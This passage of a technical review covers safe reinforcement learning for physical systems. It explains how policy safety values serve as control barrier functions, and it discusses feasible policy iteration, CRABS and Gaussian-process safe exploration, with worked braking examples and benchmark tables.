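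Evaluating a fixed policy is also an easier learning problem. The critic's target contains no maximisation over actions, so the learner cannot favour an action merely because the critic overestimates it. A designer can check the prediction for any state by running the policy from that state and recording the lowest margin. For neural networks, So and colleagues consider evaluation more attractive than optimisation because deep reinforcement learning can be less stable and require more computation.

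### The safety value of any policy is a barrier

So and colleagues proved in 2023 that the safety value of any policy is a control barrier function. Their proof covers continuous time. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control*, proved the discrete-time version, which follows almost immediately from the recursive equation for a fixed policy:

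V^π(x) = min{ g(x), V^π(f(x, π(x))) }.

1. The minimum is never larger than g(x), so V^π is negative at every failure.
2. The minimum is also never larger than V^π(f(x, π(x))). Following the policy for one step therefore cannot lower the value.
3. If V^π(x) ≥ 0, then V^π(x) ≥ (1 − α)V^π(x). Together with line 2, this means that the policy's own action satisfies the one-step condition for every α.

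A policy's safety value is a valid certificate even if the policy is poor. For a car that never brakes, the safe set contains only states where the car is stationary.

A second theorem shows that the filter built from V^π, whatever task policy it supervises, keeps the system safe starting from any state from which π alone would avoid failure. These are exactly the states with V^π ≥ 0. In each of them, π's own action keeps V^π at zero or above, so at least one such action is always available. The filter permits only such actions, so the system never leaves this set.

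On their project page, So and colleagues describe this as policy distillation. The value function records the states from which π can stay safe, and the filter uses it to keep a different policy safe, one that may not account for safety itself. With the half-braking car, for example, a task policy may accelerate freely as long as the car could still stop in time by braking at 2.5 m/s².

The theorem guarantees safety only for states that π itself can keep safe, so at 20 m/s the half-braking car still needs 80 m to stop. This is why So and colleagues call the choice of policy crucial.

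### Using the filtered controller as the next policy

Their remedy for a weak starting policy is to treat the filtered controller as a new policy and repeat the process. One round consists of four steps:

1. Run the current policy from many starting states. For each run, store the first state, the lowest margin during the run and the last state.
2. Train a network so that its value at the first state matches the smaller of two numbers, the lowest margin during the run and the network's own value at the last state.
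3. Build a CBF filter from the trained network.
4. Use the filtered controller as the policy for the next round.

This resembles policy iteration, a classical method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. If the values are exact, the second theorem guarantees that no round shrinks the certified set. It does not guarantee that the set will grow, and So and colleagues write only that one can hope for this.

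The car example shows why growth is uncertain. At 65 m and 20 m/s, the half-braking value is 65 − 80 = −15. With an action every 0.1 seconds, a filter with α = 0.1 must reduce this shortfall by a tenth at every step. The car can do this by braking at about 4.4 m/s² at first and gradually easing off towards 2.5 m/s². But repeated reductions by a tenth never eliminate the shortfall, and if the filter always applies the weakest braking allowed, the car stops about a centimetre past the wall. A small buffer in the margin would fix this case, but a greedy improvement step is more reliable. In that step, the new policy takes the action with the highest V^π at the next state instead of the smallest acceptable correction.

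So and colleagues trained with a discounted value to avoid the false constant solutions described earlier, and reduced the discounting to zero during training. They point out that the discounted value no longer satisfies the CBF condition. In their experiments, discounting also helped the rounds converge when the starting policy was far from optimal. They did not prove that repeated rounds converge for the worst-margin value.

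### What the 2023 experiments found

In the simplest test, So and colleagues used a double integrator, a point mass with limited acceleration that had to stay within one unit of the origin. They started from a suboptimal policy, and after two rounds the certified set covered almost all of the maximal safe set. They compared their method with five others: two ways of training a neural barrier, a barrier written by hand, a filter that plans ahead by trajectory optimisation, and a method that searches for polynomial barriers. Each alternative kept some region safe, but only the policy-based barrier was both as safe and as permissive as possible. On a simulated Segway, it also certified a clearly larger set than the alternatives.

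The second test used a simulated F-16 fighter jet with 16 state variables and three controls. An adversarial task policy steered the aircraft nose-first toward the ground, and the filter had to keep its altitude within limits. The policy-based barrier again kept the aircraft safe from a significantly larger region of starting states than the alternatives did. The evidence from So and colleagues is a plot of a two-dimensional slice through the state space. They do not give the size of the full 16-dimensional set, so the plot gives little indication of how much of the maximal safe set the filter recovered.

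The most relevant test for a poor starting policy involved two simulated quadcopters with 12 state variables and four controls in total. They had to stay within communication range of each other and avoid an obstacle that could move faster than they could. The starting policy flew them in circles and ignored every constraint. Within two rounds, the share of sampled states that led to failure fell to nearly zero, 90% lower than for the next best method. Some sampled states may have been irrecoverable, so even a perfect filter might not have reached zero. A hardware test then repeated the task with two real drones and a walking robot as the obstacle.

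These results suggest that a bad first policy can be a temporary problem. However, they come from a few systems with accurate models, and the method used at most three rounds on each. The theorems apply to the exact value function, and So and colleagues stress that the trained network must be verified before anyone can claim a guarantee for it.

Later work used the same idea in other settings. Zhang and colleagues learned the barrier and the task policy together for groups of robots with unknown dynamics, so they did not need a good controller at the start. Their method reached safety rates near 100% in three simulation engines with one set of training parameters. *Safe Beyond the Horizon* (2025) uses a learned policy value to discard unsafe trajectories in a sampling-based planner, and aims for a good approximation of a barrier rather than a true one.

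Evaluating a policy also creates a data problem, because a cautious policy produces data about its own actions, while the filter must evaluate the actions of a task policy, which may be very different. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* reports that values trained only on data from the safety policy were inaccurate for the task policy's actions. Its method trains on data from both policies and uses a smoother margin function. It achieved twice the success rate of earlier switching filters in tests that included a real robot controlled from camera images.

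### Simulating the policy instead of learning its value

If the equations of motion are known, simulating the policy at run time can replace training a network to predict the outcome. Knoedler, So and colleagues (2024), in *Safety on the Fly*, simulate a chosen policy for T seconds from the current state and use the lowest margin in the simulation as the safety value. They note that any policy can be used, but that the resulting safe set may be conservative.

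Ignoring everything after T seconds can also make the set include unsafe states. If the car's policy is full braking and the horizon is two seconds, a simulation that starts 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s ends with the car just touching the wall at 10 m/s. The lowest margin is zero, so the filter accepts the starting state although a crash is certain. Knoedler and colleagues proved that the shortened value is a valid CBF if, from every accepted state, the lowest margin occurs within the horizon. In their simulated Segway, a horizon of 5 seconds accepted too many states and led to failures. With 10 seconds the set was close to the true one, and extending the horizon to 30 seconds made no visible difference.

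The method also depends on its model of the dynamics. On a real quadcopter, the team tested one filter that assumed perfect dynamics and another that used the worst of 64 simulated disturbances. With the same settings, the drone collided with an obstacle on all six test trajectories under the first filter and on none under the second. The first filter could also avoid collisions, but only after the team tuned α to make it more cautious.

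Backup control barrier functions avoid the error from a short horizon by requiring the simulation to end in a small set that is known to be safe. The designer supplies this backup set and a controller that can keep the system in it permanently. The filter then certifies every state from which the backup policy avoids failure for T seconds and ends in the backup set. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a review of such methods, notes that the certified set equals the backup set when T = 0 and grows as T increases.

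For the car, stationary states in front of the wall can serve as the backup set. With half braking and a horizon of 5 seconds, the filter certifies only speeds up to 12.5 m/s, since a faster car would not stop within the horizon. It also requires a distance of at least v²/5 from the wall. Full braking raises the maximum certified speed to 25 m/s at the same horizon and halves the required distance. Doubling the horizon with half braking also raises the maximum to 25 m/s but leaves the required distance unchanged, so a longer horizon cannot fully compensate for a weak policy.

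*Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) and *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) also state that the size of the certified set depends on the designer's choice of backup controller. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* reports that hand-designed controllers, such as standard linear ones, are easy to certify but usually recover only a small part of the maximal safe set.

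That paper solves this by training the backup policy with reinforcement learning. A linear controller still keeps the system inside the small backup set, and the learned policy only has to bring the system there as quickly and safely as possible. The faster it does so, the more states can reach the backup set within the same horizon. Once this policy is fixed, a second round of training optimises the task policy within the resulting constraints. The method achieved 100% safety on a lane-keeping task and on a loop-flying task for a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables, and it performed both tasks better than all the baselines.

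The safety proof does not require the learned backup policy to be accurate, because the filter simulates what the policy does from each state. If training goes badly, the policy reaches the backup set from fewer states, so the certified set is smaller but still safe. This is a considerable advantage over a learned value function, where a training error can make the safe set too large or too small. The method does require known, deterministic dynamics and enough computing power to simulate the policy at every control step.

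### Feasible policy iteration

*Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023; revised 2025) presents a version of policy iteration that improves safety and task performance together, and proves that it converges. Alongside the usual actor and critic, the method has a third component called the scenery, a function that represents the region where the current policy avoids failure forever.

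One choice for this function is the constraint decay function γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the policy first fails. It equals 1 at a failure, falls as the failure moves further into the future, and is zero if the policy never fails. To keep to the convention that zero or above means safe, we use its negative:

F^π(x) = −γᴺ.

F^π is −1 at failure states. At all other states it satisfies F^π(x) = γF^π(f(x, π(x))), which a learner can use as a one-step update. The update is a contraction, so for a fixed policy, repeating it converges to F^π from any starting values.

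Each round of the algorithm has three steps:

1. **Policy evaluation:** compute the expected return of the current policy, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.
2. **Region identification:** compute F^π. The states where it is zero form the policy's safe region.
3. **Policy improvement:** inside the region, choose the action with the highest return among those that keep the system inside it. Outside the region, ignore the reward and choose the action with the highest F^π at the next state, which delays failure as long as possible.

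The split in the third step prevents the two aims from competing at the same state. A common alternative adds a safety penalty to the reward and adjusts the penalty's weight during training. If the weight is too low, training may favor a policy that collects more reward but sometimes fails. Too high a weight may let safety dominate even where the policy is in no danger. The exact form of feasible policy iteration needs no such weight.

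Yang and colleagues proved that the region never shrinks from one round to the next. Let π be the old policy and π' the new one. Following π' for one step and π afterwards gives a value of at least F^π at every state, because the action under π' either is selected to meet this bound or keeps the state inside the region, where F^π is already at its maximum of zero. The same reasoning applies at the next state, so following π' for two steps is at least as good as following it for one. As the argument is repeated for more steps, discounting removes the effect of the final switch back to π, so in the limit F^π' ≥ F^π everywhere. A state with F^π = 0 therefore also has F^π' = 0.

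By their convergence theorem, the largest difference between F^π and the best possible F after k rounds is at most γᵏ times its initial size. If a state in the maximal safe set still fails under the current policy after N steps, the best possible F is zero there, so the difference is γᴺ. The initial difference is at most 1, so γᴺ ≤ γᵏ and therefore N ≥ k. After 100 rounds, any safe state that the region still leaves out must be at least 100 steps from failure under the current policy. If no policy can fail after more than H steps, the region is complete after at most H + 1 rounds from any starting policy.

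The theorem for rewards is weaker. It guarantees convergence to returns at least as good as the best achievable inside the initial region, which may be tiny. Yang and colleagues respond that any later policy can count as the initial one, so the guarantee improves as the region grows.

Both theorems assume finitely many states and actions, deterministic dynamics, exact evaluation, and an update at every state in every round. Under these conditions, a poor starting policy slows learning but does not limit the final region. Real cars and robots have continuous states, and their learners use approximate networks trained on incomplete data, so the theorems do not directly apply to them.

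### How many rounds the car needs

The number of rounds depends on what information the learned function gives about states outside the region. Suppose again that the controller chooses an action every 0.1 seconds and can brake at up to 5 m/s². Braking can stop the car but not reverse it. The learner knows the dynamics, evaluates each policy exactly and updates all states in each round. If several actions look equally good, it keeps the old one.

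If the first policy brakes at half strength, its safety value is d − v²/5. Whenever the car is moving, braking harder leaves more distance and less speed at the next step, and both raise this value. Greedy improvement therefore selects full braking everywhere, and evaluating the new policy gives d − v²/10. One round of improvement recovers the maximal safe set, even though the first policy needed twice the necessary stopping distance.

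Now suppose that the first policy never brakes and that the learned function is 0 for safe states and −1 for all others. Under this policy, only stationary cars are safe. Full braking for one step reduces the speed by 0.5 m/s, so the first improvement helps only cars moving at 0.5 m/s or less. For a faster car, every action leads to a state with value −1, so the policy does not change. The second round adds speeds up to 1 m/s, and round k reaches 0.5k m/s. The learner therefore needs 40 rounds before it can certify any state at 20 m/s. If the controller acted every 0.01 seconds, the learner would need 400.

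The time to failure is a more useful signal. A car that never brakes hits the wall after d/v seconds, and full braking increases this time the most because it leaves the car farther from the wall and moving more slowly. A learner that uses the decay function with continuously measured time therefore selects full braking at every speed in the first round.

| First policy | Function outside the safe set | Certified after one round | Rounds until 20 m/s |
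|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at half strength | d − v²/5 | d ≥ v²/10 at all speeds | 1 |
| Never brake | Flat at −1 | d ≥ v²/10, but only up to 0.5 m/s | 40 |
| Never brake | Depends on time to failure d/v | d ≥ v²/10 at all speeds | 1 |

If the learner counts time in whole steps, some of this advantage disappears. At 50 m and 20 m/s, the never-braking policy would reach the failure set 25 steps after the next state, whether or not the car brakes fully during the current step. The learner then rates the two actions equally and may need further rounds to distinguish them.

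A flat function can also stop the policy from improving. Suppose a system can avoid failure only by alternating between states A and B, but the first policy goes from A to B and then fails. With a flat function, both states have the value −1, so returning from B to A scores no better than failing immediately, and the policy never changes. The decay function gives −γ² for A and −γ for B, so the learner switches to returning to A and finds the safe cycle in one round. The undiscounted worst margin can have the same problem, since every state on the way to the same failure may have the same value. This may partly explain why So and colleagues found that discounting helped when the starting policy was poor.

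An actor trained by gradient descent has a similar problem. Where the critic is flat, its gradient is zero, so the actor can't learn which action is better. In practice, a network smooths over the edge of the safe set, so nearby states get some gradient, but states far from the edge may still get almost none.

### Benchmark results

For continuous tasks, Yang and colleagues combined their method with soft actor-critic. A network estimates γᴺ for each state and action, and the learner treats an action as safe if the estimate is below 0.1. At their discount factor of 0.99, even an exact estimate falls below this threshold when failure is about 230 steps away. The practical algorithm can therefore treat irrecoverable states as safe, unlike the exact one. Yang and colleagues consider the approximation valid if a system that can avoid failure for a certain number of steps can avoid it forever.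 Inside the estimated safe region, an extra term in the actor's loss grows sharply as the estimate approaches 0.1, which keeps the policy away from the region's boundary.

The method was tested on 12 tasks: four small grid worlds, four classic control problems and four robot navigation problems. In the classic control problems, episodes started from a grid of states where safety was possible. The table gives the percentage of episodes with a violation, averaged over three random seeds.

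| Method | Car following | Lane keeping | Pendulum | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible policy iteration | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft actor-critic with an adjustable penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.9 |
| Soft actor-critic with a handmade CBF | 4.2 | 0 | 8.7 | 31.1 |
| Proximal policy optimization with an adjustable penalty | 2.8 | 8.7 | 2.9 | 100 |
| Constrained policy optimization | 4.2 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

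Only feasible policy iteration avoided violations on all four tasks. However, the percentages are consistent with grids of only 15 to 24 starting states per task, and grids that coarse could easily miss small unsafe regions.

The policies also performed well on the tasks themselves. On a scale where 0 is the return of a long-horizon planning controller and −1 is that of a random policy, they scored −0.01 on car following, −0.25 on lane keeping, −0.10 on the pendulum and −0.03 on the quadrotor. Some competing methods scored slightly higher on individual tasks without violations, such as constrained policy optimization, which scored −0.04 on the pendulum.

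Yang and colleagues also plotted the learned regions of the four classic problems during training. The regions grew steadily towards the maximal ones, as the theory predicts for the exact algorithm. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows the same pattern in an example where a policy has to slow down in time. After 10 iterations, the policy's safe region was small and fast-moving states led to violations, but after 10,000 the region was close to the maximal one. All these problems had few enough state variables for the researchers to calculate or approximate the maximal region. On the robot navigation tasks, feasible policy iteration had near-zero rather than zero violations, and Yang's team did not compare the learned regions with maximal ones.

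Another limitation is that the policy can fail many times before its region becomes large, though this is usually acceptable in a simulator. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) point out in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* that a system learning in the real world needs every intermediate policy to be safe as well, so it can collect data only from within the region it has already certified.

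## Exploring only inside a region already certified

A real robot that falls may need repairs, and in medicine or on public roads a single failure may be unacceptable. Luo and Ma (2022) argue in *Learning Barrier Certificates* that for such uses a learner may have to avoid failures altogether, during and after training, rather than just reduce their number. Yang and colleagues' 2026 paper on safe exploration adds that many robots have no accurate simulator, and that even a policy trained in simulation faces uncertainty when it continues learning on the real system.

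If a learner stays inside its certified region, the initial region determines which data it collects and therefore how far the region can grow.

### Learning about failures without having any

According to Luo and Ma, critics trained on observed safety costs learn what is unsafe by contrasting safe trajectories with unsafe ones, so they can't be trained without failures. Suppose the cost is 1 at a failure and 0 elsewhere, and the car has never hit the wall. Every cost in the data is then 0, and a critic that predicts 0 for all states and actions fits the data perfectly. The data contain no sign that 30 m is too close at 20 m/s until the car crashes. Pessimistic critics, which deliberately overestimate danger, reduce failures but don't eliminate them. Some certificates also depend on failures. The method in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately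 Safe Guarantees* (2026) marks states as unsafe if they came before a violation in a sampled trajectory.

The argument is weaker if the learner observes a graded margin instead of a cost. A car that brakes fully from 50 m at 20 m/s records a lowest margin of 10 m. From many such runs, a network could learn the formula d − v²/10 and extrapolate to states where the margin reaches zero. It would not need a crash in its data, but the extrapolation would be untested.

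Luo and Ma make the extrapolation explicit by learning a model of the dynamics. The designer already supplies the failure set, so the learner only needs to learn which states lead to it. For each state and action, a calibrated model predicts a set of possible next states that always contains the true one. If every predicted path from a state avoids failure, the real path does too.

Model uncertainty shrinks the certified region. Suppose gentle braking tests show only that full braking slows the car at between 4 and 6 m/s². The learner has to assume 4 m/s², so it requires a distance of v²/8, or 50 m at 20 m/s, although 40 m is enough at the true rate of 5 m/s². If further tests narrow the range to between 4.8 and 5.2 m/s², the required distance falls to about 42 m.

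### How CRABS works

Luo and Ma's algorithm, CRABS (Co-trained Barrier Certificate for Safe RL), needs a starting policy that never fails from the start state, but this policy may be useless for the task. Each round then has four steps:

1. Collect data with a noisy version of the current policy, under a safeguard.
2. Refit the dynamics model to all the data so far.
3. Train a certificate h for the current policy.
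4. Improve the policy's reward while keeping it within what h certifies.

The certificate h must meet three conditions. It must be zero or above at the start state x₀ and negative at every failure state. Wherever h(x) ≥ 0, the policy's action must also lead to h(x') ≥ 0 for every next state x' that the model predicts as possible. This third condition is the one-step condition from earlier with α = 1, applied to a single policy.

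The form of the certificate takes care of the first two conditions:

h(x) = 1 − softplus(φ(x) − φ(x₀)) − B(x).

Here φ is a neural network, and softplus(z) = log(1 + eᶻ) is always positive. B is a function written by the designer that is about 0 at ordinary states and greater than 1 at failures. At the start state the two network outputs cancel, and since softplus(0) is about 0.69, h(x₀) is about 0.31. At a failure, B alone makes h negative. Both results hold for any network weights, so a poor random initialization cannot exclude the start state or include a failure. To write B, the designer needs to know the failure set but not the irrecoverable states. (In the experiments, B reached 1 only when an angle or position exceeded its limit by 1%, so the form did not strictly exclude a thin strip of failure states.)

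The third condition requires training. The algorithm searches the certified region for states from which the policy might leave it, then adjusts the network to reduce the worst violations. It keeps 10,000 candidate states and moves them in random steps that favour larger violations. Because h changes little between updates, each search can start from the previous search's candidates. Luo and Ma preferred random steps to plain gradient ascent because separate gradient searches tend to end at the same state.

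The dynamics model consists of five neural networks trained on the same data but with different random starting weights and batches. Their five predictions form the set of possible next states, and a state meets the third condition only if all five lie inside the region. The predictions usually differ more where data are scarce, which makes it harder to certify states there.

During exploration, the algorithm draws 100 actions from the noisy policy and looks for one that all five networks predict will keep the system in the region. If it finds none, it uses the current policy's own action, which h already certifies. This safeguard should rarely be needed, because data collected while it is active only show what the existing policy does. In step 4, a modified soft actor-critic gives very low values to actions that might take the system out of the region. The algorithm then searches for violations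 again and corrects the policy.

A certificate could also meet the third condition by covering very few states. To discourage this, Luo and Ma add the average of max{0, h_old(x) − h(x)} to the training loss, which penalises h wherever it falls below the previous round's certificate, h_old. If this term is zero everywhere, the new region contains the old one. The term has a small weight and is not a strict constraint, so the region can still shrink in places. The region can also grow as the model becomes more accurate.

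### Zero failures on four tasks

Luo and Ma tested CRABS on two simulated systems with two tasks each. They designed three of the four tasks so that high rewards require going close to the safety boundary.

| Task | System | What earns reward | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | Pendulum, 2 state variables | Holding the pole upright | Tilt above 86° |
| Tilt | Pendulum, 2 state variables | Holding the pole at about 24°, the largest angle at which it can stay balanced | Tilt above 86° |
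| Move | Cart with a pole, 4 state variables | Moving the cart far from the centre | Tilt above 11°, or cart too far out |
| Swing | Cart with a pole, 4 state variables | Swinging the pole to large angles | Tilt above 86°, or cart too far out |

Luo and Ma compared the algorithm with four others. Soft actor-critic and constrained policy optimization received the same kind of safe starting policy. RecoveryRL and SQRL, which use safety critics, received 40,000 steps of offline data, half of them from a random policy. Failures in the offline data were not counted.

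CRABS had no failures in any of its four runs on each task. The other methods produced at least 80 unsafe trajectories on the pendulum, and across the tasks they typically had hundreds of failures before reaching decent rewards. Safety did reduce reward, as soft actor-critic had the highest total rewards on Move and Swing. CRABS still reached reasonable rewards on all four tasks and learned faster at the beginning. A variant with a hand-made barrier failed many times.

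Plots from the Move task show the certified region growing from round to round. At first the five networks' predictions agreed only near the starting policy's trajectories, and the area of agreement expanded as CRABS collected more varied data. The starting guess therefore did not permanently limit the certified region in these small systems.

The count of zero excludes any failures that occurred while Luo and Ma trained the starting policy. They ran ordinary soft actor-critic for 100,000 steps with no safeguard, checked the policy every 10,000 steps and kept the first safe one. For a real robot, the starting policy would have to come from somewhere else, such as a simulator or a cautious hand-written controller. On Move and Swing, CRABS also began with a dynamics model trained on 500 safe trajectories.

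Luo and Ma state that they do not aim to provide a formal guarantee, and two gaps in their method would make one difficult. The search may miss violations because it follows a finite number of candidates over an uneven surface. The five networks may also share the same error. For example, if every braking test took place on a dry road, they might agree closely about braking on ice and all be far too optimistic. Luo and Ma expected larger systems to be harder because an accurate model would need much more data. Even on these small systems, a run took about 12 hours on one graphics processor, except on Swing, where it took 60 hours, including 33 to learn the barrier.

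### Why a separate safe region stays undiscovered

Even a perfect safe explorer may never find the whole maximal safe set. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, worked out the largest set that any such method can certify from a given starting set. In their problem, a robot knows how its actions move it but does not know the safety margin g(x) at places it has not visited. It can measure margins to within an error ε, and it knows that the margin changes by at most L per unit of distance. A new state x can join the certified set S only if it passes three tests:

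- **Safety:** some state y in S has g(y) − ε − L · distance(x, y) ≥ 0.
- **Reachability:** one action leads from a state in S to x.
- **Return:** a path from x leads back to S through states that pass the safety test.

Repeating the tests until no more states qualify gives the largest set that any algorithm can classify as safe without risking a visit to an unsafe state. Turchetta and colleagues proved that their algorithm finds this set, up to accuracy ε, after a finite number of measurements, and that with high probability it never visits an unsafe state.

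The robot can be stopped by a gap that contains no failures. Suppose it moves along a path in steps of 1 m, with L = 1 per metre and ε = 0.2. From a position with a margin of 2, it can certify the next one, because 2 − 0.2 − 1 = 0.8. Where the margin falls to 1.1, it cannot, because 1.1 − 0.2 − 1 = −0.1, even if the next position's true margin is also 1.1. The robot therefore never learns about a wide, safe plain further along the path. Steps of 0.5 m would let it cross the gap, since 1.1 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.4. Smaller steps do not help if the path crosses a stretch of real failures with no way around it.

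The final set therefore depends on where exploration starts, no matter how much data the robot collects. Under the three tests, two starting sets lead to the same final set only if each lies within the set that can grow from the other. This dependence is stronger than a critic's dependence on its starting values, which disappears after enough exact updates.

The return test also excludes some states that meet this report's definition of safe. Turchetta and colleagues simulated a rover on height maps of Mars, in a 120 by 70 m area with a steep hill and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. A rover that can stop safely at the bottom of the crater will avoid failure forever, but the return test excludes the crater because the rover could not get back out. In simulation, the algorithm explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe action. A version without the return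 test soon got stuck, and random exploration eventually attempted an unsafe action.

### When the dynamics are unknown

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) extended this approach to systems with unknown dynamics. It uses a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at a goal state and must fall at every step toward it. The states with c − v(x) ≥ 0 form a safe region if v falls at every state in the region except the goal. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an error bar to each prediction, estimates the next state. The learner certifies a region only if v falls even at the pessimistic end of the error bars. As measurements narrow the error bars, the learner can raise c to enlarge the region.

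Their main theorem compares the learner with an oracle that starts from the same safe set and is given the next value of v to within ε at every state already in the set. With high probability, the learner certifies at least as much as this oracle after a finite number of measurements, and its data collection never takes the system outside the true safe region. Even the oracle cannot extend its set across a gap. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that unreachable parts of the state space limit any safe exploration scheme. Their regions are also connected by construction, so they could not represent a second, separate safe region.

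A practical version of the algorithm, which kept the safety check but gave up the guarantee of full exploration, was tested on a simulated pendulum. The starting policy came from a model with too low a mass and no friction, and it was stable only in a small region. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown but still lay inside the true stable region, and the pendulum never fell.

In more recent work, Yang and colleagues alternate between finding the largest safe region under the current uncertain model and using data from that region to rule out possible next states. They proved that the region cannot grow unless data from inside it reduce uncertainty outside it. Reducing uncertainty there requires assuming continuity, usually through a Lipschitz constant, which limits how quickly the dynamics can change between nearby states and actions.

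The first test used a double integrator with integer states and actions. By default, the learner knew the exact dynamics within a radius of 2 around the origin. The table gives the share of the maximum safe set, counted in state-action pairs, that the learner eventually found.

| Setting | Rounds | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 8 | 100% |
| Initial model error of 10 instead of 2 outside the known region | 11 | 100% |
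| Known region of radius 1 instead of 2 | 2 | 0.44% |
| Known region reduced to radius 0 | 1 | 0.04% |
| Lipschitz constant assumed to be 1.90 instead of the true 1.73 | 10 | 100% |
| Lipschitz constant assumed to be 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| Lipschitz constant assumed to be 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |

A larger initial model error only slowed exploration, but a slightly smaller known region stopped it almost completely. The whole-number grid probably exaggerates the drop in coverage between Lipschitz constants of 1.90 and 2.00, because one grid step away from a known transition, a constant of 1.90 allows 9 next states and a constant of 2.00 allows 13. Real systems may lose coverage more gradually, but the mechanism is the same. If the first region yields too little information about its surroundings, the learner cannot add the states that would provide more.

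On a pendulum, the same method found about 52% of the maximum set with its default settings and 10% when the initial model error rose from 3 to 4. Yang and colleagues suggest that an approximation in their procedure for ruling out next states may cause part of the shortfall. They report no violations in any experiment.

The way a method extrapolates from its data also affects how much it can certify. In a test with two state variables and 100 noise-free observations, *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (2026) compared two ways of building a safe set from the same data. The basic method recovered 51.3% of the true safe set, while versions based on a Gaussian process recovered 68.3% to 78.8%, depending on the probability setting.

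These methods may be unable to proceed without a safe start. If the first safe region is empty, the algorithm of Yang and colleagues stops in its first round. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes a similar difficulty for learners that plan against pessimistic estimates. Early in exploration, there may be no policy that satisfies the pessimistic constraint, even if safe policies exist.

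### Newer methods and what they count as safe

Many safe-exploration methods reset the system between trials, which is often impossible outside the laboratory. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) removed the need for resets in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*. Their controller executes only plans that return to a known safe set under every model consistent with the data. Among these plans, it looks for one that would reach an informative state under at least one of the models. The system then either reaches that state as predicted or deviates from the prediction, which also provides information about the dynamics. The controller can replan before completing the return, as long as a return remains possible.

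Prajapat and colleagues proved that the controller learns the dynamics to a chosen tolerance in finite time and stays safe with high probability. They demonstrated the controller on autonomous racing and drone navigation tasks. Their guarantee covers only safe policies reachable from the initial ones through gradual changes. To find others, the system would have to execute policies that might be unsafe.

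*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts from a cautious policy trained on offline data or in a simulator. At each step, its algorithm, SOOPER, adds the cost incurred so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the learner takes its proposed action and then follows the cautious policy. If the total reaches the safety budget, the cautious policy takes over. The learner can therefore visit states that the cautious policy would avoid, as long as it can still hand over control in time.

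An ensemble of networks models the dynamics, and an actor-critic trains inside that model. Simulated episodes end where the cautious policy would take over, with a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what that policy would earn. This encourages the actor to find safe behaviour that earns more. On a real remote-controlled race car that had to get past three obstacles, SOOPER roughly doubled the starting policy's reward and stayed within its safety budget throughout training, over five repetitions. The budget limits the expected total cost, so the car could meet it and still sometimes fail.

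*Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani, 2026) addresses random dynamics, where ruling out failure completely may be impossible. The method learns a barrier together with the policy and uses it to limit the probability of failure. Rescaled and converted to the sign convention used here, the barrier h is at most 1 everywhere, at least 1 − η at the start and at most 0 at failures. If h falls by no more than c per step on average, the probability of failure within T steps is at most η + cT. With η = 0.01 and c = 0.0001, the bound is 3% for 200 steps and 11% for 1,000 steps. Unless c is zero, the bound eventually exceeds 100% and gives no assurance.

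Violation counts also depend on how the learner checks its actions. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports zero violations during training on two robot navigation tasks when a filter simulated the outcome of each action. When the filter used a learned value function instead of simulation, it prevented many violations but not all.

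## Choosing the certificate's form by hand

The exploration methods above build their certificate while the system runs. Many control engineers instead write the barrier by hand before training and use reinforcement learning only for the task policy or a few of the barrier's coefficients. A filter based on such a barrier works from the first step, when a learned critic would still be close to its initial values. It also needs little data, and engineers can interpret it. In h = d − v²/10, for example, the 10 is twice the braking rate, so engineers can lower it if the brakes may be weaker than assumed.

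*Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2021) argues that once a policy trained on observed failure costs becomes safe, those costs disappear from new data and the learner gradually loses its information about where the danger is. Such learners therefore keep failing occasionally even after they converge. A hand-written barrier that falls as danger approaches provides a warning signal without any failures.

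### A filter that guards exploration

Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, combined a hand-written barrier with an ordinary learning algorithm. The designer supplies a rough model of the dynamics and a barrier h that is linear in the state. A Gaussian process estimates what the model gets wrong and attaches an error bar. At each step, the filter finds the smallest correction to the policy's action that satisfies

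h(x') ≥ (1 − α)h(x) − ε

at the pessimistic end of the error bar. The slack ε is zero unless no available action meets the condition without it.

As data arrive, the error bars shrink and the filter permits more actions, so the car can drive closer to the edge of the set h ≥ 0. But the data don't change h, so they can't enlarge the set.

The slack also shows what happens if the barrier demands too much. Adding ε/α to both sides of the condition gives

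h(x') + ε/α ≥ (1 − α)(h(x) + ε/α),

so h + ε/α satisfies the usual one-step condition. If the filter never needs more slack than ε, including in the enlarged set, the system stays where h ≥ −ε/α. With α = 0.1 and a slack of 0.05, h can fall to −0.5. Cheng and colleagues call this graceful degradation. It limits how far the system strays, but the enlarged set may contain failures.

In a 2019 pendulum test, the model overestimated both mass and length by 40%, and the pendulum had to stay within 1 radian of upright. Two standard learning algorithms kept it within this limit throughout training when they used the filter, but violated the limit severely without it. Under the initial policy, the filter held the pendulum near the limit. By the end of training, the learned policy kept it upright without the filter intervening.

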